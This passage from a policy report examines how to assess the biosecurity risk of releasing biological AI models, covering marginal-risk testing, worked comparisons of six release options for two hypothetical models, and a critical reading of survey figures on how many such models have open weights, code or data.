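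Outsiders also can't check the classification against their own release records, because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* as a deliberate choice to avoid spreading hazardous information. The precaution is sensible, since a public list of the most worrying tools would help people who want to misuse them. But it means an assessor can't look up a particular model in the index, and nobody outside the project can find out whether a borderline release was counted as open.

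With only 13 tools, the classification of one borderline release noticeably changes the result. The share would have been 54 percent if the researchers had classified one fewer tool as fully open, and 69 percent if they had classified one more. If the 13 were a random sample from a large population of high-concern tools, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 82 percent. But the researchers deliberately chose frontier tools, so the uncertainty in applying the figure to other tools may be even greater.

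The figure also can't show that dangerous tools are more likely to be open than harmless ones, because availability counts towards the composite score and so made open tools more likely to be rated Red. A fair comparison would group tools by capability rating alone and compare the share of open tools in each group. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5 percent of all 57 finalists have at least one open component, but that is a much weaker condition than being fully open, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

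The 23 percent rated Red applies to the finalists, not to all 1,131 tools. The finalists were chosen because they were advanced, so the share among the remaining tools may well be much smaller. Applying 23 percent to the full list, which gives about 260 high-concern tools, could therefore overstate the total.

The eight tools do support the more modest conclusion that, by 2025, some of the tools specialists considered most concerning were already open in some sense. If their weights were downloadable, new access rules would come too late for those tools but could still affect later versions.

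### The planned Risk Index Observatory

Because most of the finalists were so new, the 2025 ratings will go out of date quickly. RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory to replace this one-time assessment with a continuously updated one. It plans to add automated web searches for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field would then help with a first screening based on the tools' technical descriptions, and experts would review those that seemed to need it.

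The observatory would itself use a form of managed access, publishing summaries and charts on a website but giving the detailed assessments only to trusted government audiences.

RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and their release plan, and get a risk estimate with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate. Its most useful feature may be that a developer could keep the model's characteristics the same and change only the release plan to see how the estimated risk changes.

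A language model that reads only descriptions could rate a tool's availability incorrectly, for example if the weights announced in a paper were never released. Expert reviewers will therefore need to open the links, at least for tools near the boundary between two groups.

### Marginal risk as a test

A rating such as Red or Amber describes a tool, but a decision to publish also depends on what else people can already get. Marginal risk is the difference between what someone could do with the new release and what they could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed this idea into a procedure for models with widely available weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which an assessor can apply to a biological model as follows:

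1. **Specify the threat.** Decide who might misuse the model, and for what.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Find out what that person could do with the tools and information already available.
3. **List the existing defences.** These might include customer screening by companies that make DNA.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Compare the new model with the existing tools on the same tasks.
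5. **Judge how hard the added risk would be to defend against.** A defence may still work, or may need changes that take years.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

In the fourth step, the assessor compares the new model with the best public one. Suppose, for illustration, that a new protein model's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with laboratory measurements. Releasing it probably adds little if the best public model scores 0.48 on the same measurements, but it might add a great deal if that model scores 0.20. The assessor must still ask whether the improvement matters in practice, because a better prediction may not remove the obstacle that was stopping someone.

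The result depends on the baseline. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* summarises an earlier policy brief that suggests comparing a release with closed models or with technologies that existed before. For example, a university might already host a model on a free public website and now want to publish its weights. Compared with the website, the download adds privacy, unlimited use and the ability to modify the model. Compared with the tools that existed before the website, it also adds the model's whole capability. An assessor needs to make both comparisons, since otherwise the university could release a risky capability in two stages and describe each as a small change.

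Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as bioweapons. They also found that people who disagreed about these risks had often examined different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions. For example, a study of what a model can do and a study of how well DNA companies screen their customers might reach opposite conclusions about risk without contradicting each other.

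Since then, comparisons have become more common but not routine. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with rival models before releasing it. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. This may be partly because a shared baseline is often hard to establish, as Zhang notes. Two teams may choose different tools, or use the same tool with different levels of skill.

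*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends that studies of biological tools report how much a tool adds to existing ones, including the internet. It also suggests training a model only on data from before a certain date, then testing it on problems beyond those data. This would help distinguish a model that can make new predictions from one that mostly repeats published results, which a reader could find without the model given enough time.

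### Whether small additions accumulate

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Each developer compares its model with the latest public tools, finds only a small difference and publishes. The next developer then compares its model with a higher baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that each new release reduces the remaining work needed for some harmful task by 5 percent. After 20 such releases, each of which looked unimportant on its own, about 36 percent of the original work remains (0.95^20).

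Defenders of the test would usually argue that it correctly describes the decision each developer faces. In this example, the twentieth release removes less than 2 percent of the original work. Blocking it would leave the other 19 in circulation and deprive legitimate users of whatever the model offered them. It would be unfair to hold the last developer responsible for the whole change.

This argument is convincing about the last release but not about the whole series, because if every developer reasons this way, none ever has a reason to stop. An assessor can address this by adding a second comparison, with a fixed baseline such as the tools available on 1 January 2025. The first comparison helps a developer decide about one model. The second is more useful to a government or funder, which can respond to the accumulated change with measures such as better DNA screening or stricter conditions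 on future grants.

Another weakness of a moving baseline is that new tools don't always add capability in equal steps. A modest tool might supply the missing piece in a longer process, and testing it by itself could miss that effect. The assessor should therefore compare what someone can do with the existing tools and the new one together against what they can do with the existing tools alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* likewise calls for research on how biological tools interact across the whole process that leads to harm.

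The baseline should include only what people can obtain on the day of the assessment. A developer may well be right that a competitor will soon publish something similar, but if several developers each use that argument, they could together bring about the release they all called inevitable.

Even a careful comparison can become outdated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm a model could cause later, partly because others can fine-tune it. It proposes setting explicit triggers for a new evaluation. For a biological model, sensible triggers might be a new public dataset on the same subject, a published fine-tuned version, or an AI agent that can operate the model for a novice.

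### One model under six releases

Suppose an institute has trained a model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its behaviour. In tests, the model clearly outperforms every public tool at one task that biosecurity experts consider moderately concerning. The institute trained it on public sequences and 20,000 of its own laboratory measurements, using 10^22 operations. A training run that size costs about $35,000 at the price used earlier for rebuilding a model. The finished model runs on a single graphics processor.

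The institute is considering six releases, each with a paper describing the method. "Inference code only" adds the software for running the model. "Code and data without weights" adds all the code and data. "Non-commercial open weights" adds the weights and the inference code, but not the training code or the institute's measurements. "Vetted hosted access" lets approved users send requests to the model on the institute's servers.

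| Release | Who can obtain the capability? | What does it cost them? | Can the institute detect or stop misuse? | Can it withdraw the release? | Can outsiders check its claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Specialist teams with a laboratory | New measurements, new code and a training run | Not if a team rebuilds the model | No, readers keep the method | Hardly; they can judge the argument but can't test the model |
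| Inference code only | The same teams | Slightly less, because they have the exact architecture | Not if a team rebuilds the model | No, copies of the code remain | They can inspect the design but not confirm the results |
| Code and data without weights | Teams that can train a model, then anyone if one of them posts its weights | About $35,000 for one successful run, plus salaries and failed runs | No | No | Mostly, by searching the data and retraining the model |
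| Non-commercial open weights | Anyone who can run the software | A computer with one graphics processor | No | No | They can test the model, including altered versions, but can't search the institute's measurements |
| Everything open | Anyone who can run the software | The same, and adapting the model is easier | No | No | Yes, almost completely |
| Vetted hosted access | Approved users, and specialist teams working from the paper | An application, perhaps a fee | Yes, within the service, if it monitors requests | Yes, it can close the service | Approved users can test outputs; deeper checks need special access |

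The model's capability is the same in every row, but the number of people who could use it ranges from a few specialist teams to anyone with a suitable computer. That number grows most when the institute publishes either the weights or the code and data together. Adding inference code to the paper makes relatively little difference, because the main obstacle is still the lack of access to the private measurements.

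The row for code and data is the easiest to misjudge. The weights are withheld, so a database that records only whether weights are available would list the release as closed. But many laboratories could afford the $35,000 training run, and once one of them posted its weights, everyone else would be in the same position as if the original weights had been open. Withholding the weights might delay others for much longer if the training run cost $3.5 million, and would achieve almost nothing if it cost $350.

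Non-commercial open weights and the fully open release differ less for biosecurity than you might expect from their labels, because anyone can run the model in either case. The fully open release makes the model easier to adapt and includes measurements that might help someone train a different one, but it also lets outsiders check what the institute trained on. Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit of outside checks depends on the measurements. If they are the most hazardous part of the release, the institute could publish the code and let auditors search the data on the institute's computers.

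The answers also depend on whom the assessor has in mind. For a lone individual with few resources, the first three releases are nearly the same as no release until someone else posts a trained model. For a well-funded group, they mostly save time and money. RAND expects that higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught may be more likely to deter such a group. Hosted access could provide either only if the group used the service.

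For this model, vetted hosted access seems the best starting point, since it serves many legitimate users and is the only option that lets the institute stop misuse or close access later. The institute should also consider how much its paper reveals, because hosting does not protect against a team that can rebuild the model from it.

A change in the baseline could reverse this recommendation. Suppose that a year later another group publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The institute's model would be as capable as before, but publishing its weights would now add little risk, and might let researchers compare the two models or run the institute's version on private data. The old assessment would still be correct for its date, but the institute would need a new one.

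### The same releases for a low-capability model

Suppose the institute has a second model, which finds probable errors in DNA sequencing data. Public programs already do this nearly as well, and experts have found no task relevant to misuse that the new model does better. Training it on public data took 10^18 operations, which would cost about $3.50 at the same price.

| Release | Who can obtain the capability, and at what cost? | Can the institute detect or stop misuse, or withdraw the release? | Can outsiders check its claims? | What do users lose compared with full openness? |
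|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Competent programmers, for some days of work | No | Only by rebuilding the model | They have to write and train it themselves |
| Inference code only | Competent programmers, for less work | No | Only by training it | They have to train it themselves |
| Code and data without weights | Anyone who can train a small model, for a few dollars | No | Yes, by retraining it | A little time |
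| Non-commercial open weights | Anyone who can run the software, for almost nothing | No | They can test it but can't see exactly how it was trained | Companies can't use it, and adaptation is harder |
| Everything open | Anyone who can run the software, for almost nothing | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Vetted hosted access | Approved users, for an application; programmers can also rebuild it from the paper | Only within the service | They can test its outputs | Convenience, and use on data that may not leave a hospital |

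The institute would have little control over this model under any of the six releases, because outsiders could easily rebuild a model this small. It should still publish everything, because the model has no known hazardous capability and restricting access would cost the institute money and inconvenience its users. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that biological tools differ in risk, and it leaves many tools for harmless classification and quality control outside the main focus of its brief.

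An assessor can't prove that the second model is harmless. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The case for openness therefore also relies on the model's narrow purpose, its public training data and the existence of similar programs. Finding an unexpected use for the model later would be a reason to reassess it.

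Adding scores for capability and availability can hide the difference between the two models. Suppose an assessor rates added capability from 0 to 3 and availability from 1 to 4. These scales are illustrative, and the Global Risk Index doesn't necessarily work this way. The first model gets 3 for capability and 1 for availability, because only vetted users can access it, through a hosted service. The second gets 0 for capability and 4 for availability, because everything is open. Both models total 4, as if they deserved equal concern.

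Multiplying gives 3 for the first model and 0 for the second, which is more sensible. But this works only because the capability scale includes zero. If the scale ran from 1 to 4, the products would be 4 × 1 and 1 × 4, and the models would tie again. A scoring system needs a way to record that a model adds nothing to what people can already do, and openness should not raise such a model's score.

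### Errors to check for

A single yes-or-no field for openness would hide most of the distinctions in the first table. "Paper only" and "vetted hosted access" might both be recorded as "closed", although the institute can supervise use only in the second case. "Code and data without weights" could be recorded as either, depending on who filled in the field. The Centre for Future Generations argues against dividing advanced models into open and closed for policy purposes. Zhang also calls the division reductive, but keeps it for weights, because developers face a definite choice about whether to release them to the public. A yes-or-no field is fine if it records only whether the weights are public and other fields cover the code, data and hosted access.

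Assessors might also mistake a licence for a barrier. If the institute replaced its non-commercial licence with one that permits any use, none of the answers in the first table would change. A risk score that falls sharply because of the words "non-commercial" is probably measuring legal permission.

Rating filtered and unfiltered versions of a model as one can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose a developer hosts a large model trained on all its data and publishes a small one trained without hazardous data. On the illustrative scales, the large model might score 3 for capability and 1 for availability, and the small one 1 and 4. Multiplying each model's scores gives 3 for the large model and 4 for the small one. Combining the large model's capability with the small one's availability would give 12, although neither model has both scores. The opposite combination would give 1 and make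 both models look safer than they are. The small model may also need a second capability rating for what it can do after further training, because Maiwald and colleagues found that such training could cheaply undo the filtering.

An assessor who leaves out benefits can rank tools by concern but can't justify restricting one of them. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and more widely distributed decision-making power among the benefits of open models. For a biological model, the assessor can name the likely users and ask what they would lose under a more restricted release, as in the last column of the second table. The assessor should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If a similar model is already freely available, a new release adds little danger, but it may not help vaccine researchers much either.

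## Reading surveys of how open biological AI models are

Governments writing rules for biological AI models need to know how common each kind of release is, and an assessor who has classified one model may also want to know. Several groups have counted open biological models, but their percentages differ widely, mostly because they counted different models or defined "open" differently.

### How Epoch AI found 1,196 models

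Epoch AI's newer database, which has seven access tags, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. The accompanying report is dated 20 February 2026 on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

The team searched three academic databases by keyword and topic and got roughly 34,000 results. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" for inclusion in the survey, based on its title and abstract. Papers labelled "yes" or "maybe" went on to a full-text check. The team's software couldn't retrieve 643 papers, so staff downloaded 478 by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy one by one.

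Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then extracted the details of each model from its paper, including what the developers had released. A researcher reviewed every field for 72 models that counted as "notable", for example because they had a paper in *Nature* or *Science* or more than 100 citations. AI alone annotated the other 1,124 entries (94 percent of the total), except that staff checked any safeguards the language model reported.

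Epoch AI instructed the language model to list each official version of a model separately when a paper described several. A team that publishes one model in five sizes can therefore count as much as five teams that publish one model each.

### The main figures

The numbers in the last column are the shares multiplied by 1,196.

| What the developers provide | Share of models | Approximate number |
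|---|---|---|
| Open inference code | 58% | 694 |
| Open data | 46% | 550 |
| Open training code | 28% | 335 |
| Open weights | 23% | 275 |
| API access only | 3.8% | 45 |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | 38 |

The conversion assumes that each share refers to the whole database. Epoch AI doesn't specify which total it used for the access figures, and for some other results it uses only the models with the relevant information, such as the 865 with a known organisation.

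Epoch AI writes in its summary that "most models share their code and data". "Most" is correct for inference code but not for training code. It is also wrong for data, which 46 percent of models share, so no more than 46 percent can have both open code and open data. A policymaker who read only the summary might conclude that outsiders could run or retrain most of these models, which the table doesn't support.

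The share of models with safeguards depends heavily on whether the count includes frontier language models, the most capable general systems, such as GPT-5.2. The database has only about 20 of them, but they account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Among the other models, 1.4 percent, or about 17, have safeguards. Roughly 11 of those use safety techniques applied after training, and about six exclude hazardous data. The frontier language models hardly affect the share of models with open weights, because they make up less than 2 percent of the total.

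The manual check could remove safeguards that the language model had wrongly reported, but it could not find those the model had missed. Epoch AI didn't assess whether any safeguard worked. Many biological models have no hazardous ability to guard against, so a low share of models with safeguards isn't alarming in itself. The share among models with a concerning capability would be more informative.

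### What the totals reveal about overlaps

The same model can appear in several rows of the table, and the totals alone don't show how often. But at least 35 percent of the models, about 420, must have public code for running the model (inference code) without public weights. The share is 58 − 23 = 35 percent if every model with open weights also has open inference code, and higher if some of them lack it.

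The same method gives limits for other combinations. The largest possible overlap between two groups is the size of the smaller group. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of their percentages minus 100, or zero if the result is negative.

| Combination | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Open inference code without open weights | 35% | 58% |
| Open data without open weights | 23% | 46% |
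| Open inference code and open data | 4% | 46% |
| Open training code and open data, without open weights | 0% | 28% |
| Inference code, training code, weights and data all open | 0% | 23% |
| None of the four open | 0% | 42% |

The fourth row covers models that outsiders could retrain without the original weights. It could include up to 335 models or none.

At most 23 percent of the models, or about 275, can be open in every part. If developers decided about each part independently, about 1.7 percent would be (0.58 × 0.46 × 0.28 × 0.23), or roughly 20 models. The real number is probably higher than 20, because a developer who shares one part is likely to be more willing to share the others.

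Narrowing these ranges further requires the database itself, which lists all of a model's access tags together. Epoch AI has made it public, with only the information about safeguards removed, so readers can find the true overlap by counting the entries that have all four tags. Entries with no tags need a separate count, since a blank may mean only that the paper didn't describe access.

### Whether 23 percent is too low

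The language model could apply a tag only if it found a supporting quotation in the paper. If a paper includes the sentence "our code is available on GitHub", and the weights are in the same online folder, the language model should record the code but not the weights. It would also miss weights that the developers released after publishing the paper, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

Life scientists can also share weights, data files and links to training datasets through *BioAIrepo*, a pilot repository from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). A survey based on papers would find those weights only if a paper mentioned them. For their healthcare survey, Alkaeed and colleagues searched repositories as well as papers, which is slower but avoids some of these omissions.

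The figure could also be too high if developers promised weights in a paper and never posted them, or if the language model mistook weights available on request for a public download. These errors seem less likely to dominate, because each tag needed a quotation. The true share is probably above 23 percent, but the report doesn't include enough information to tell how far above.

Epoch AI revised its instructions over several trial runs but does not report testing how accurate the access tags are. The team could have tested this on the 72 notable models by comparing the language model's original answers with the researcher's corrections. Even that test might overstate overall accuracy, since well-known models tend to have better documentation.

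An outsider could run a more representative test by choosing 100 models at random from those without the weights tag and searching for their weights. If 20 were downloadable, the estimated share for the whole database would rise from 23 to about 38 percent (23 + 0.20 × 77), with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The tester should also check a sample of models with the tag for weights that are missing or restricted.

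Such a correction would also change the overlaps. If all the newly found weights belonged to models with open inference code, the minimum share of models with code but no weights would fall from 35 to about 20 percent. Apart from rounding, the limits in the table are exact for Epoch AI's tags, but they hold for the models only if the tags are correct.

The other tags may have similar problems. Epoch AI's published instructions have no label for inference code, so readers can't tell from them how the team arrived at 58 percent. The figure for open data may be too low, because 159 models trained at least partly on the Protein Data Bank, whose raw data are public. If their papers only name the archive, the language model may have left out the open data tag.

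The figure for open weights may still be low partly because some developers don't release them. Many of these models come from small university groups, and a group that publishes a model that takes little compute to train might expect other researchers to train it on their own data.

### Models that the survey does not include

Epoch AI's searches could find only models with papers, so they missed many commercial ones. NTI reports that companies such as Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. Counting every private model would lower the share with open weights but would not change the number of models the public can download, and that number may matter more for biosecurity.

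Manlangit and colleagues found other gaps when they used the database to study the governance of protein engineering. They started with 361 protein engineering models. These did not include ESM-2 and ESM3, because Epoch AI classes them as general-purpose, and one influential protein design tool was missing from the database. Their study was a short hackathon project, but anyone who filters the database by category could also miss relevant models that are classed elsewhere. The database also begins in late 2024, so an older tool may be missing even if people still use it.

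### Counting models ignores how much people use them

These percentages count every model equally, regardless of how widely it is used. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models, about one in five, are fine-tuned versions of an existing model. Of these, 58 build on some version of ESM-2, 15 build on ProtBERT, another protein language model and the next most common starting point, and seven build on AlphaFold 2.

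ESM-2 came out in 2022, before the period the survey covers, so its open weights contribute little or nothing to the 23 percent, although 58 of the models in the survey depend on them. If Meta had kept the weights private, that figure might barely have changed, but many of the teams that built on ESM-2 would have had to start from a different model or train their own.

An open base model also makes it easier to replace private models built on it. Suppose a university fine-tunes ESM-2 to predict enzyme stability and keeps the new weights private. Another team can download ESM-2 and, if the fine-tuning data are public, repeat the last stage of training, which usually needs the least compute. A survey would correctly record the university's weights as unavailable, but their absence wouldn't mean the capability was hard to obtain.

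Download counts would measure use better than a count of models, but imperfectly, because one person may download the same file many times and a university may download it once for hundreds of researchers. For biosecurity, the most useful measure would combine how many people use a model with what it can do.

### Why earlier surveys give different answers

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written soon after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, described a dataset of nearly a hundred models and reported that the "vast majority" had freely available code and weights. The much lower figure of 23 percent from about two years later isn't evidence of a trend, because the two datasets are too different. The first covered a small group of sequence models, including many of the best known, while the new one includes hundreds of obscure models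 and relies on statements in their papers.

Epoch AI later expanded its first dataset into the database this report calls "earlier" or "older". Villalobos and Atanasov announced the expansion in 2025 and wrote that the database covered more than 360 models, prioritising recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Epoch AI said it systematically reviewed the literature from 2020 onwards but included older models only if they were already important in the field. It described the database's coverage as low.

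In the documentation for that database, Epoch AI gives the example "Open weights (unrestricted)" beside the field for a model's accessibility, followed by "24%, 87 out of 368 models". The 24 percent is the share of models for which the field was filled in, whatever the answer. The field was empty for the other 281. A reader who mistook 24 percent for the share with open weights and compared it with the newer 23 percent would conclude, without evidence, that openness had stayed the same.

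The size of a database can also be misleading, because it depends on how hard people searched and so can't show how fast the field is growing. According to Epoch AI, the earlier database grew from 368 models in June 2025 to 383 by 25 May 2026. The newer survey found more than three times as many models from a period of about a year and a half.

The two surveys' overall figures for safeguards cover different kinds of models. Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3 percent of the models in their database, which was limited to models trained directly on biological data. The newer survey's figure of 3.2 percent includes frontier language models. Without them it is 1.4 percent, which is the nearest comparison. This lower figure doesn't show a decline, because the earlier database favoured the most capable models, which tend to have more safeguards.

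Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, state that 3 percent of 375 biological tools have safeguards. The total of 375 falls between the two sizes of Epoch AI's earlier database, so this is probably Epoch AI's finding repeated, not independent confirmation of it. The report's 23 percent figure is the share of leading tools with high misuse potential and does not measure open weights.

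### Why 23 percent and 61.5 percent can both be right

The Global Risk Index's figure of 61.5 percent "fully open source" means eight of the 13 tools that it rated as most concerning, while Epoch AI's 23 percent covers a broad range of models released since late 2024. Even if all eight tools were in Epoch AI's database, they would make up less than 1 percent of it and would hardly affect the total.

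The two figures also measure different things. Epoch AI counted models with downloadable weights, but "fully open source" might refer only to code. If so, the closest figure in Epoch AI's survey may be the 58 percent for inference code.

The index also has a smaller sample, so its figure would be far less certain than Epoch AI's even if both groups were random samples. Epoch AI's margin of error would then be only about 2.4 percentage points, but the weights it missed could easily change its figure by more than that, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix this.

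A better way to find out whether dangerous tools are more often open is to compare capability and openness across the same tools. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between the 57 tools' misuse-relevant capabilities and their accessibility. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With so few tools, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so a weaker relationship could easily have been missed.

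The choice of models can also raise the figure well above 61.5 percent. *Biological Foundation Models*, an online index, listed 323 models and resources in June 2026 and tagged 228 of them, or 71 percent, as having open code and weights. Its tags are "best-effort", and an index meant to help researchers find usable models will favour open ones. The 71 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole field, but a scientist choosing a tool from a similar list may find that most of the options are open.

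### A checklist for any openness figure

Before quoting a percentage, a reader should try to answer these questions:

- **Which models did the survey count?** Check the dates, the categories and whether the survey favoured famous, capable or easily available models.
- **What does "open" mean?** Find out whether the figure refers to inference code, training code, weights, data or all of them, and whether restricted licences count.
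- **What is the percentage a share of?** It might be all models, only those with information, or even the share of entries that someone has filled in.
- **How did the surveyors find out?** Reading papers, opening links and running the software can give different answers for the same model.
- **How did they treat missing information?** If "not stated" counts as "not open", the figure will probably be too low.
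- **Did anyone check a sample by hand?** Look for an error rate for the openness field itself.
- **How many models are behind the figure?** In a small group, reclassifying a single model can noticeably change the result.
- **Does the claim need use or capability as well?** A count of models measures neither.

In a database of 1,196 models released since about September 2024, Epoch AI recorded downloadable weights for about 23 percent, mainly by using AI to read the developers' papers. It would be inaccurate to summarize this as "only 23 percent of biological AI models are open".
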